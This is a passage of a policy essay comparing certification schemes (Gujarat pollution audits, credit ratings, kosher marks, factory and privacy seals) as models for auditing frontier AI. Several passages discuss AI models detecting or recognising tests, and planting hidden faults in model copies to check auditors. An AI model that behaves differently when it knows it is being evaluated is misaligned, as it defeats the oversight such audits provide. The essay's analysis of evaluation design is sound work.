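The researchers ran a second experiment that more than doubled the number of government inspections. The board issued more citations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The estimated reduction was about half that from the new audits, so inspections may have helped somewhat.

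### The same auditors on different terms

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked for plants in both groups at the same time. These firms' readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new terms than under the old ones. A smaller comparison, which uses backchecks to account for real differences in pollution, gives a result in the same direction but with less certainty.

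The audit firms had evidently known how to measure pollution all along, so accreditation would have missed the problem. The result can't be due to honest auditors volunteering for the new scheme, because it compares each firm's work in one group with the same firm's work in the other. A firm that became more scrupulous because it was earning more, or because researchers were watching it, should have improved in both groups.

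The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every treatment plant got all four and the sample was too small to divide further. There is some non-randomised evidence on two of them. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors in the control group reported more accurately after a recent backcheck. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks could take a higher fee and report as before. Even with backchecks, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose whom to hire.

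When customers can choose who inspects them, competition can make the problem worse. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) linked competition among vehicle emissions testers in New York to more lenient testing. A driver whose car fails can go to a more lenient tester next time, so a strict tester risks losing business.

AI auditors would face temptations similar to those of credit raters and factory auditors. Governments may want to license many more evaluators to relieve the shortage of qualified ones, but this could make audits more lenient if developers still choose their own auditors.

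Gujarat's old system, in which plants selected and paid their auditors, is a fair model of AI auditing today, because AI developers also choose and usually pay theirs. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man and doubted that anyone needed a long and expensive experiment to prove that independent auditors are better, and the result was certainly predictable.

### What Gujarat did next

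Gujarat adopted most of the package. Its revised scheme of January 2015 provides for random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that software assigns the auditors so that neither they nor officials can influence the choice. The plants pay the fee.

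Conditions for the reform were unusually favourable because industry, auditors and the board all agreed that the old audits were failing, and the board had helped to design the experiment. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports how accurate the auditors have been since, which matters because Duflo and colleagues warned that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. The researchers estimated that the extra checking costs only about $180 per plant a year.

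Other authorities have copied parts of the design. In the Indian state of Odisha, the State Pollution Control Board (2017) chose auditors at random for mid-level polluters and paid them itself. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment. They leave fees to later guidelines and do not expressly provide for backchecks. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, subject to written reasons and a senior official's approval. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students, Adeel and Thakur, in Law and Other Things, objects that this makes the auditor's role merely advisory and that nobody has to publish the audits. A foreign government would have a stronger objection, because a state that can overrule its auditors can also protect the companies it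 favours.

Rival governments would have trouble even agreeing on how to draw an auditor at random, because each would suspect software that the other controlled. They could instead each submit a secret number and use the sum to pick an auditor from a list that both had approved. But that list would be short, because only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model, whereas 42 audit firms worked in the Gujarat study in its first year. A developer could stay on good terms with every organisation on the list.

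### Carbon offsets and the missing true value

A company that buys a carbon offset pays for someone else's project, such as protecting a forest, and counts the carbon saved against its own emissions. Auditors vouch for the saving, but Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, published in Science, that auditors cannot do this reliably. Most of the closely scrutinized projects greatly exaggerated their benefits, and more than 80% of credits might not reflect real cuts.

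Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) examined 95 projects that earlier research had identified as overstated. It found that 64% of the auditors approved by Verra, the largest registry, and still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of them. The researchers chose projects with known faults, so this figure doesn't estimate how often audits fail, but it does make it hard to blame the overstated projects on a few bad firms.

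These auditors work for the projects they assess, much like those in Gujarat's control group, so their record is not evidence against random assignment and central payment. But the market lacks two things that helped the reforms in Gujarat. One is someone who reads the audits and wants them to be accurate. According to the study, as quoted by Drilled, sellers, buyers and registries "all gain when projects claim more credits". Gujarat's board wanted accurate readings and punished the worst plants.

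The other is a true value to check against. A credit represents the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the project. A backchecker can recount the trees but has no way to measure how many would be standing if nobody had paid to protect the forest.

A rival government would want to know if a model was dangerous, so a shortage of readers who want an accurate audit is mainly a problem within one country, where the developer, its customers and a government eager to lead may all prefer a pass. Readers in every country, however, lack a true value to check the audit against. That makes it much harder to tell whether a better-paid auditor is right, though it doesn't weaken the case against letting developers choose and pay their auditors.

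### What a backcheck of a model audit would be

Backchecks would be easy for some claims about AI models. Suppose an auditor reports that a model refused 97% of requests for help with a cyberattack. A second laboratory could test the same version, with the same safeguards and tools, on fresh requests from the same pool. If it finds a refusal rate of 70%, the first auditor should have to explain the difference. In one respect a model is easier to recheck than a factory chimney, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model, whereas the smoke an auditor measured disperses. If the model is open-weight, a rival bloc can run the backcheck in its own laboratories.

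A chimney reading measures the pollution itself, but a refusal rate is only a proxy for a model's danger. No instrument measures what the model will do next year when a determined criminal uses it with a new tool. Two laboratories might agree because they used the same weak test, or because the model detected that both were testing it. The second laboratory can prove the first wrong by getting the model to plan an attack that the first thought was beyond its ability, but if both fail, a more skilful tester might still succeed. Under Gujarat's pay formula, an AI auditor could earn the top rate by agreeing with a backchecker who had missed the same danger.

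In their report to the funder, Duflo and colleagues mention a proposal by the economist Rahman for checking auditors' reports against a known true value, much as an employer might secretly add $20 to the till and see whether the cashier reports the surplus. In Gujarat this would have meant encouraging plants to pollute more, which the researchers considered impractical. It is more practical with AI models, because a laboratory could train a hidden fault into a copy of a model, mix the copy in with ordinary ones and see whether the auditor finds it. Chinese and American institutes could prepare such copies for each other's auditors. Each side would then have its own evidence of the other's skill, though only at finding the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant. The auditors must also not be able to tell the faulty copies from the real models. Otherwise, a certifier under orders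 could catch every planted fault and still pass its own country's model.

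## Credit ratings and kosher marks: why competition weakened one and not the other

Gujarat stopped polluting plants from choosing their auditors, but most certifiers, including credit rating agencies and kosher agencies, still compete for clients who choose and pay them. The rating agencies gave their top grade to securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008, while the main kosher agencies have kept a reputation for strictness among the people who depend on them most. AI evaluators are in much the same position, so it matters why the outcomes differed.

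### How honest raters can produce inflated ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Agencies grade bonds from AAA, the safest, down to D, for default, and each step is called a notch. Borrowers want high ratings because investors accept less interest on highly rated bonds.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed that audit shopping can inflate ratings even if no agency is biased. In their model, each agency makes an honest forecast that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The borrower collects the forecasts and publishes the most favourable one, and investors take it at face value.

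The size of the inflation follows from a short calculation. Suppose two agencies make independent, normally distributed errors X and Y, each averaging zero with standard deviation s. The larger error equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them:

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The first term averages zero, so all the inflation comes from the gap. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and the average size of such a variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. So:

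average inflation = ½ × √2 × s × √(2/π) = s/√π ≈ 0.56s

With three agencies the figure is 3s/(2√π), or about 0.85s.

If agencies' forecasts for an ordinary company's bond err by about a quarter of a notch, choosing the better of two ratings gains the borrower only 0.14 notches, which is hardly worth a second fee. If forecasts for a complicated security err by two notches, the gain is 1.1 notches. Skreta and Veldkamp use this difference to explain why borrowers could pay for ratings from the 1970s without obvious inflation until recently. Shopping for the best rating became worthwhile when securities became complex enough for honest agencies to disagree. Evaluators of frontier models have no settled methods and probably disagree a good deal, so a developer would gain a lot by shopping among them.

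The same effect weakens a pass-or-fail certificate. The table uses the illustrative figures from the first section, in which half of all models are safe, a safe model passes an honest test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. It assumes the developer tries several honest auditors and publishes a single pass.

| Honest auditors tried | Average inflation of the best rating | Chance that an unsafe model gets at least one pass | Reader's justified confidence after a pass |
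|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.56s | 19% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.85s | 27% | 79% |
| 5 | 1.16s | 41% | 71% |

Having five honest auditors leaves the reader about as unsure whether a model is safe as having one auditor with a 30% chance of approving every model on its government's orders. If the developer had to pass two auditors' tests, passing both would justify 99% confidence that the model is safe, but about one in ten safe models would fail.

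These figures assume that auditors' errors are independent. Auditors who use similar tests make similar mistakes, so developers gain less by shopping among them, but a second opinion also adds little. Readers who knew how many auditors a developer had tried could correct for the selection, for example by subtracting 0.56s from the better of two ratings. This would require developers to disclose every evaluator they approached, including those they dropped before a final report. Ship certifiers have a related rule for owners who change certifier.

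### What happened when borrowers began to pay

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. In the four years between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the borrowers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

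Until 1974, Moody's rated bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging borrowers, its ratings rose until they matched Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save a borrower some $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general improvement in borrowers' finances cannot explain why S&P caught up.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The comparison measures how high the ratings were, not how accurate, so S&P might have been too strict before, but that doesn't explain very well why only these ratings rose.

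### A third agency enters

Many officials hoped that more competition would make credit rating agencies more careful. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this idea using the rise of Fitch, long a distant third behind Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. The paper examined whether Moody's and S&P behaved differently where Fitch had gained more market share.

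Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings in industries where Fitch had a larger market share. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share, a typical variation in the data, had an effect equivalent to upgrading one company in five by one notch. With controls for each company's characteristics and finances, the effect was closer to one company in nine, and the statistical evidence was weaker.

The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch was weak, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch was strong. Both figures come from one of several specifications. Ratings also explained less of the difference in bond prices where Fitch was strong.

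Skreta and Veldkamp's model cannot account for this, because borrowers could not hide an unwelcome rating issued by either older agency. Moody's and S&P rated practically every corporate bond that Fitch did. Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation may explain it. An agency that expects decades of high profits has a strong reason to protect its name, and a new competitor reduces those expected profits.

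Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to rule out such differences, for example by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 share alone, so the disagreement is partly about which statistical correction to trust.

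Evidence from outside the United States is also mixed. After American regulators recognised a Japanese agency, JCR, S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to its ratings elsewhere, as Becker and Milbourn would expect, according to research summarised by HKUST (2023), a university in Hong Kong. Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021) found in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* that Moody's and S&P rated government debt higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a Canadian agency, did. Competition probably weakened corporate ratings somewhat, but this evidence does not justify a general rule that more certifiers mean worse certificates.

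### Mortgage securities and the agency's own model

The damage was much greater in the market for collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds, often backed by home mortgages, that a bank divides into slices. The lowest slice absorbs losses first and the AAA slice last. The rating agency decides how large the AAA slice can be, and the bank wants it as large as possible because many investors will buy nothing riskier.

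*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) uses one large agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 to compare the AAA slice that the agency's statistical model implied with the slice the agency approved. The approved slice was larger in 84% of cases, and on average the agency added 12.1% of the whole CDO to it. The weakest CDOs gained most, with the agency raising the AAA slice from 43% of the CDO to 69% for the fifth that had the smallest slices according to the model.

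CDOs with larger adjustments had more downgrades later. Neither the manager's experience nor protections such as insurance, which might have given analysts good reasons to overrule a model, explained the adjustments. Griffin and Tang (2012) reported the same pattern in the published version.

The banks could use the agencies' rating software for free, so they often knew the likely rating before they applied. If talks went badly, a bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency. AI developers would have much the same advantage if they could run an evaluator's tests privately before hiring it.

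*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares two departments of a single agency. The department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored them afterwards, which had different financial incentives. The monitoring department's assumptions would have been a useful warning, so lack of skill was not the agency's only problem. The result resembles the one in Gujarat, where the same audit firms reported differently on different terms.

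*Rating Shopping or Catering?* separates two ways in which competition could have inflated these ratings. Banks could have picked the most generous of several honest opinions (shopping), or agencies could have adjusted their own results upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient (catering). The paper found that agencies did make such adjustments. It also found that slices with AAA ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than slices with only one. If shopping were the only cause, the slices with two ratings should have been safer.

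A rule that developers must publish every evaluation would therefore stop them from hiding an honest bad result, but it wouldn't stop evaluators from relaxing their tests to match a competitor's. Investigators might not find proof that evaluators had done so. Examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, went through more than two million emails and found little besides a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst wrote of a deal that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The rating agencies maintained that nobody had compromised their standards.

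### The public board that never sat

In 2010 Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed taking the choice of rater away from the banks, much as Gujarat's reformers later did with random assignment. *Franken, Wicker, Schumer, Nelson Take On Conflicts of Interest*, from Senator Wicker's office, describes a board under the SEC, made up mostly of investors, that would assign an agency to give each security its initial rating. A bank could still buy further ratings, but the public would be able to see and compare them all.

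The Senate passed the amendment, but the final Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and recommended no particular system. It was concerned, among other things, that banks would keep shopping for the additional ratings. At a public meeting the following May, all three large agencies opposed the board, as Carrier Management (2013) reported. S&P's president argued that the board could create new conflicts of interest and be expensive and slow. Scott Garrett, a Republican congressman, objected that investors would take an official assignment as the government's endorsement of the rating.

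The senators wrote again that July to press for rules, according to *Sens. Wicker, Franken Push SEC to Implement Credit Ratings Industry Reform*, from Senator Wicker's office. Ten years later, an SEC commissioner's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M* still listed a rule on borrower payment as an agency agenda item. Gujarat's auditors had agreed that the old audits were failing, but the rating agencies were making good money from the existing system and had no reason to help replace it.

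Returning to investor payment might not have been enough either. American life insurers now buy many bonds with private ratings, which only the paying investor sees. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, estimate that privately rated investment-grade bonds default as often as publicly rated bonds three notches lower. Insurers need less capital to hold highly rated bonds, so they can profit from inflated ratings even though they bear the risk. The insurers whose capital requirements rose most under a recent reform also increased their use of private ratings most.

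Bloomberg's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) describes a separate study that reached a similar conclusion. Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* reports that KBRA, a rating agency, disputes the study's findings. Since January 2026, insurance regulators have been able to contest ratings they find unreasonable. Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Ratings Face Fresh Scrutiny From Global Watchdogs* (2025) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, is concerned about ratings shopping in private markets.

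Who pays therefore matters less than whether the people relying on a certificate lose out when it is wrong.

### Why the main kosher agencies stayed strict

Kosher food follows Jewish dietary law, which forbids foods such as pork and shellfish and requires meat and milk to be kept separate. A shopper cannot taste whether an emulsifier came from a pig or a soybean, or whether a factory cleaned its equipment properly after a batch containing milk. Food companies therefore hire a kosher agency, which approves the ingredients, sends inspectors and lets the company print the agency's mark on the package.

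In *Kosher* (2013), the law professor Timothy Lytton counts more than 300 kosher certification agencies in the United States. A handful of large ones dominate industrial food, led by the Orthodox Union, whose mark is a U inside a circle. Companies choose and pay their certifier and can switch to a cheaper one, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Lytton still considers kosher certification a success of private regulation, for several reasons that depend on one another.

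Lytton puts the number of American kosher consumers at more than 12 million, of whom only about 8% are religious Jews. This small group reads labels closely, calls agencies with questions and tells others about mistakes, and the other buyers benefit from its vigilance. A food company gains little by hiring an agency whose mark observant customers ignore, so it has a commercial reason to choose one they trust.

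Regulations and investment contracts barred many funds from holding bonds below investment grade, and capital requirements depended on ratings, so a high rating was valuable to a bond issuer whether or not investors believed it. An AI certificate could become valuable in the same way if a law required developers to have one before selling a model and accepted every licensed certifier's mark equally. Developers would then want whichever accepted certificate was easiest to get.

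The large kosher agencies also have brands to protect. The same mark appears on thousands of unrelated products, so a scandal at one biscuit factory can make customers doubt the mark on soup and salad dressing as well. One client's fee is unlikely to be worth that risk.

But the rating agencies had famous brands too, and their executives told investors that reputation mattered more than revenue. Reputation was a weak check on them because, as Becker and Milbourn point out, defaults are rare and may come years after the rating. Anyone who traces an ingredient to its source can catch a kosher agency's lapse much sooner.

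The people best placed to judge a kosher agency's work are those at other kosher agencies. Suppose the Orthodox Union certifies a chocolate biscuit that contains a flavouring certified by a smaller agency. If that agency has overlooked an animal product in the flavouring, the biscuit isn't kosher and the Orthodox Union's mark is wrong. The Orthodox Union therefore has to know how the smaller agency works, and can refuse its certificates if the work is poor. The flavouring company would then lose the biscuit maker as a customer and probably move to a stricter agency.

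Competition therefore pushes ingredient suppliers towards strict certifiers, because a supplier with a lenient certificate can't sell to part of the market. This mutual dependence is the most promising feature for certification between rivals, since each certifier checks the others to protect itself, even without goodwill. It also gives large agencies power over small ones, which they could misuse to keep out a competent newcomer.

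AI products also have ingredients. An American company might build a medical assistant on a Chinese open-weight model, and an auditor certifying the assistant would need to know whether the model had a hidden fault. The auditor would therefore have a reason to examine the Chinese certifier's work on the model and to reject it if it was careless. Certifiers in the two countries would depend on each other more evenly if Chinese companies also built products on American models, but the leading American models are mostly closed and their developers do not offer them in China.

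### Kosher failures and the limits of the evidence

Kosher supervision was unreliable at first, despite competition. Fraud was widespread in American kosher meat in the early twentieth century, and estimates from the 1910s and 1920s suggested that around half of the meat sold as kosher in New York was not. Many supervisors took their pay directly from the slaughterhouses and butchers they supervised. Lytton describes price-fixing, racketeering and murder in the trade.

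The later kosher agencies trained their inspectors and adopted common standards. The company pays the agency, which pays the inspector, so an inspector who reports a violation does not lose his wages. The agency still depends on the client, but it has many other clients and a reputation to protect. AI evaluators are in a weaker position because there are only a few frontier developers, and an evaluator that lost one as a client could lose much of its work.

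Serious frauds have happened since. In 2006 residents of Monsey, an Orthodox community north of New York City, learned that a trusted local meat seller, supervised by a respected rabbi, had been selling non-kosher chicken as kosher. In 2013 a private investigator filmed the owner of Doheny Glatt Kosher Meats, a large Los Angeles supplier, bringing in boxes of meat while the supervisor was away. The Rabbinical Council of California withdrew the supplier's certification just before Passover.

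Local certifiers supervised both businesses, which sold mainly to households, shops and caterers. No national agency relied on their meat for thousands of other products, so nobody with a comparable interest was checking them. The cases fit Lytton's explanation reasonably well, but they also show that devout, attentive customers can miss a fraud for a long time.

The evidence that the main kosher agencies are strict is much weaker than the evidence on Gujarat's auditors or the credit raters. Lytton worked from interviews and historical records. Nobody has sent a second team of inspectors, unannounced, to a random sample of kosher factories and published how often the agencies were wrong, so the agencies could be somewhat less strict than people believe.

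Many kosher inspectors also share their customers' faith, would consider issuing a false certificate a sin, and live among people who would shun them for it. American and Chinese evaluators share professional standards but no such community, so a certification scheme between their countries would have to rely more on mutual checking than the kosher agencies do.

### Raters and their home countries

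The large American kosher agencies are private and have little occasion to favour their own government. Credit agencies rate governments, including their own, so their ratings can be tested directly for national loyalty. *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* (Fuchs and Gehring, 2017) compared the government ratings of nine agencies based in six countries. It tested whether an agency rated its home country, and countries with close ties to it, more favourably than other agencies did, after allowing for economic and political conditions.

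Those conditions explained most of the variation, but the agencies did favour their home countries. They also favoured countries with economic or cultural ties to their home country, and the bias grew after the financial crisis began. Geopolitical alignment did not seem to be the cause.

The result is partly reassuring, because it offers little evidence that agencies follow their governments' foreign policy. But it also means a certifier can be biased without government orders. Analysts may know their own country better and worry less about it, or they may share the outlook of the banks and officials around them. Legal independence from the government would not remove such a bias, and a rival could reasonably discount the certificate even if it believed the certifier was honest.

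The large rating agencies have downgraded the American government despite their home bias. S&P took away its top rating in 2011, Fitch did so in 2023 and Moody's in 2025. Each downgrade probably made the agency more credible abroad, and an AI certifier would probably gain credibility in the same way by failing a company from its own country.

The Beijing agency Dagong Global Credit Rating, founded in 1994, offered itself after the 2008 crisis as an alternative to the American raters, which its chairman blamed for the crash. Its first government ratings, in July 2010, put China above the United States. The SEC refused to recognise Dagong that year because it doubted the agency could comply with American rules on records and inspections. Dagong's low opinion of American debt was not absurd, since American agencies later downgraded that debt themselves, but foreign readers had an obvious reason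 to suspect a Chinese agency that rated China above the United States.

In August 2018 Chinese regulators suspended the rating agency Dagong from new bond-rating business for a year, after finding that it had sold expensive consulting services to companies it was rating. Dagong had promised to correct the failings of its American competitors, but it repeated their best-known conflict of interest. Adding a second certifier in the rival bloc therefore doesn't ensure honest certificates, because its clients can capture it too.

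The regulators who punished Dagong were Chinese, which suggests that China's government also wanted accurate ratings at home. But the remedy for Dagong's closeness to its clients created a new difficulty for foreign readers. In 2019 a state-owned investment company took a majority stake in Dagong, so the government now controlled an agency that rated its debt.

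## Factory certificates: passing on paper and failing in practice

Clothing brands in Europe and America buy from thousands of factories that their own staff seldom visit. Many rely on social audits, which examine how a factory treats its workers and whether its building is safe. As with bonds, the company being examined often chooses and pays the certifier. In Karachi, a fire exposed a bad factory certificate three weeks after it was issued, whereas investors may wait years to learn that a bond rating was wrong.

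### Ali Enterprises

On 20 August 2012 the jeans maker Ali Enterprises received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that covers health and safety, wages, hours and child labour. On 11 September a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. According to a federal report summarised in Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, the building had no fire alarms and both exits on the second floor were permanently locked. An illegal wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

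Social Accountability International (SAI), a New York non-profit, wrote the standard, and an affiliate accredited the certifiers. One of them was RINA, an Italian company founded in 1861 to inspect ships. RINA issued the certificate but left the inspection to RI&CA, an unaccredited Pakistani firm. According to The New York Times' *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012), RINA never visited the factory and dealt with RI&CA by telephone or at meetings outside Pakistan.

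RI&CA's inspections led to 118 SA8000 certificates between 2007 and 2012. Bureau Veritas, a larger firm, awarded 46 in Pakistan over a period twice as long, so RI&CA's inspections were producing certificates at about five times the rate. Meanwhile, the Pakistani government offered factories up to 400,000 rupees ($4,100) towards an inspection, but paid the whole sum only if the factory passed. In 2011 SAI advised its three certifiers in Pakistan to stop taking this money unless they could show that they were impartial. Two stopped and RI&CA carried on. A team of English monitors had also told SAI they were worried about RI&CA, and the accreditor increased its oversight but took no further action.

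Another inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, examined the factory in 2010, 2011 and July 2012 for a European company that was considering buying from it. He found a locked fire exit every time. On his last visit, managers showed him forms on which employees had supposedly confirmed their safety training, but the employees told him they had neither received the training nor signed the forms. The owners answered that they had SA8000 and did not care whether he passed them.

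Shaikh's visits are the most telling evidence in the case, because RI&CA inspected the same building between 25 June and 5 July. Managers staged conditions for visitors. One former worker told Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on audit days, and others said managers threatened to dismiss anyone who told auditors the truth. A capable inspector could evidently see past this in an ordinary visit.

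RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard when it was audited and that conditions changed in the two months before the fire. RINA has declined to release the audit report, so outsiders cannot test this claim, and Shaikh's locked exit is evidence against it. RINA is more convincing when it says that a certifier cannot verify day-to-day practice and does not replace the state's enforcement of safety law. But buyers treated the certificate as a substitute for that enforcement. The German discount retailer KiK, the factory's main customer, wrote in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that it had ordered in good faith. The outside auditors it used had returned until they found no remaining fire-safety problems, and the SA8000 certificate then seemed to confirm their work.

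### What followed in court

Pakistani investigators first considered a short circuit and later concluded that arsonists had set the fire in an extortion dispute. A court sentenced two men to death in 2020. Aaj News' *SC acquits two death-row convicts in Baldia Town factory fire case* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court acquitted both on 10 June 2026, giving them the benefit of the doubt. The cause is therefore still disputed, but arson would not excuse the locked exits.

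Three bereaved parents and a survivor sued KiK in Dortmund for €30,000 each. In January 2019 the court ruled that they had sued too late under Pakistani law, so it did not decide whether KiK was liable, according to DW's *German court rejects Pakistani KiK lawsuit* (2019). By then, after a long campaign, KiK had agreed to payments totaling $5.9 million.

RINA was able to give its critics' demands much less attention. An Italian prosecutor opened a criminal investigation, according to *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* by ECCHR, a legal group that supports the families. The families and their allies also complained to the Italian National Contact Point, the government office that handles breaches of the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Mediation in 2019 produced a settlement that the complainants signed but RINA refused to sign, according to the OECD. The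 office then recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture without admitting liability. It explained that it could not publish its conciliator's report because RINA did not agree (Italian National Contact Point, 2020). In 2021 RINA said it would arrange scholarships for children in Pakistan.

ECCHR concludes that certificates generate a great deal of trust at almost no legal risk to the issuer. ECCHR is involved in the dispute, but the Karachi case supports its conclusion so far. The issuer would probably face even less risk if the certificate were used in a rival bloc, since an injured American would have to win a case against a Chinese certifier in a Chinese court or collect a judgment from it abroad.

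### A safety programme that nobody checked

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme offers better evidence of how often companies meet a standard only on paper than one terrible case can. American factories must report their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to the programme, so members can be compared with non-members.

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, when the industry's reputation was still suffering from the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member had to adopt six codes containing over a hundred management practices. The codes specified procedures but not the results companies had to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves each year,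 the chief executive signed the assessment, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for its size and industry, so that a large plant would not look dirty merely for being large.

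Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. After joining, they improved no faster than other firms. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but this difference disappeared once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so the study doesn't establish that membership made firms perform worse. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier than they were relative to other firms.

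The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the programme's effect can be judged only by comparing members with non-members. Without that comparison, a member could have cited its own falling emissions as proof that the programme worked. AI companies that publish safety frameworks will be able to make the same argument as their models improve for other reasons, and too few frontier developers operate without such frameworks to allow a comparison.

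King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's self-regulation, which other research had found effective. The nuclear association was backed by a government regulator and twice gave it assessments. The regulator did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that sanctions from "informed outsiders" may be necessary, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

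The chemical industry later brought in outside verifiers. In 2002 its association responded to the study by pointing to a modernised management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that successful programmes often use third-party checks and cites a government report that credits his research with helping to reform Responsible Care. That is encouraging, but his judgement is about programmes in general and doesn't measure how much cleaner the certified chemical plants became.

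### Who makes a certified company comply

Companies with an outside certificate still differ in how fully they comply with the standard. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, studied firms in China that all held certificates to ISO management standards, the family that now includes ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. The firms chose how fully to comply, and they complied more where their customers cared about the standard, monitored them and seemed likely to punish a lapse.

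A reader who saw only the certificates could not have told these firms apart. The firms' customers had much of the useful information, but an AI developer's customers would struggle to provide it. A carmaker can visit its supplier and measure the parts, while a hospital that uses an AI model through the developer's servers has no comparable way to check whether the developer followed its own release procedure.

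Audit results also depend on who conducts the audit and who pays for it. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined records of social audits. In a later summary, Hugill and colleagues describe the sample as nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had visited the supplier before, had less training or experience, or were all men, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit.

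Nobody repeated these audits to find the true number of violations, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. A returning team might report fewer violations because the factory had fixed those found on the last visit, and suppliers that volunteer to pay may run better factories. Still, the finding about payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, where random assignment ruled out such explanations.

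The finding about familiarity is hard to act on in AI, because an auditor who has spent a year with a developer's systems will understand them far better than a newcomer, and the field has few specialists to rotate. One compromise would be to keep an experienced team but add a new member for each audit, preferably one nominated by the other bloc.

### TRUSTe and the wrong applicants

A voluntary certificate can be a bad sign if the companies with the most to hide are the keenest to get it, a problem economists call adverse selection. TRUSTe, then a non-profit, sold seals that websites could display to show that they respected visitors' privacy. eWEEK pointed out that TRUSTe's income came from the sites it certified.

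Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that looked for sites with spam, spyware and similar hazards. In a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. The gap remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type. In the later paper, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, he found it again when he looked only at complex commercial sites. BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better.

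Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. But a 12% failure rate does not show that the right applicants failed. TRUSTe also described its standards as rules for handling personal information, and a site can follow an honest privacy policy while sending a lot of spam. Visitors who saw a seal of trust, however, were unlikely to make that distinction.

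The calculations in earlier sections assumed that safe and unsafe models were equally likely to come forward for testing. Suppose instead that developers of unsafe models are twice as likely to apply, because they have more need of reassurance to offer. With the original illustrative figures, in which 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones pass, a pass from an honest certifier justifies 83% confidence instead of 90%. The damage is greater if models can recognise the test, so that 55% of unsafe ones pass:

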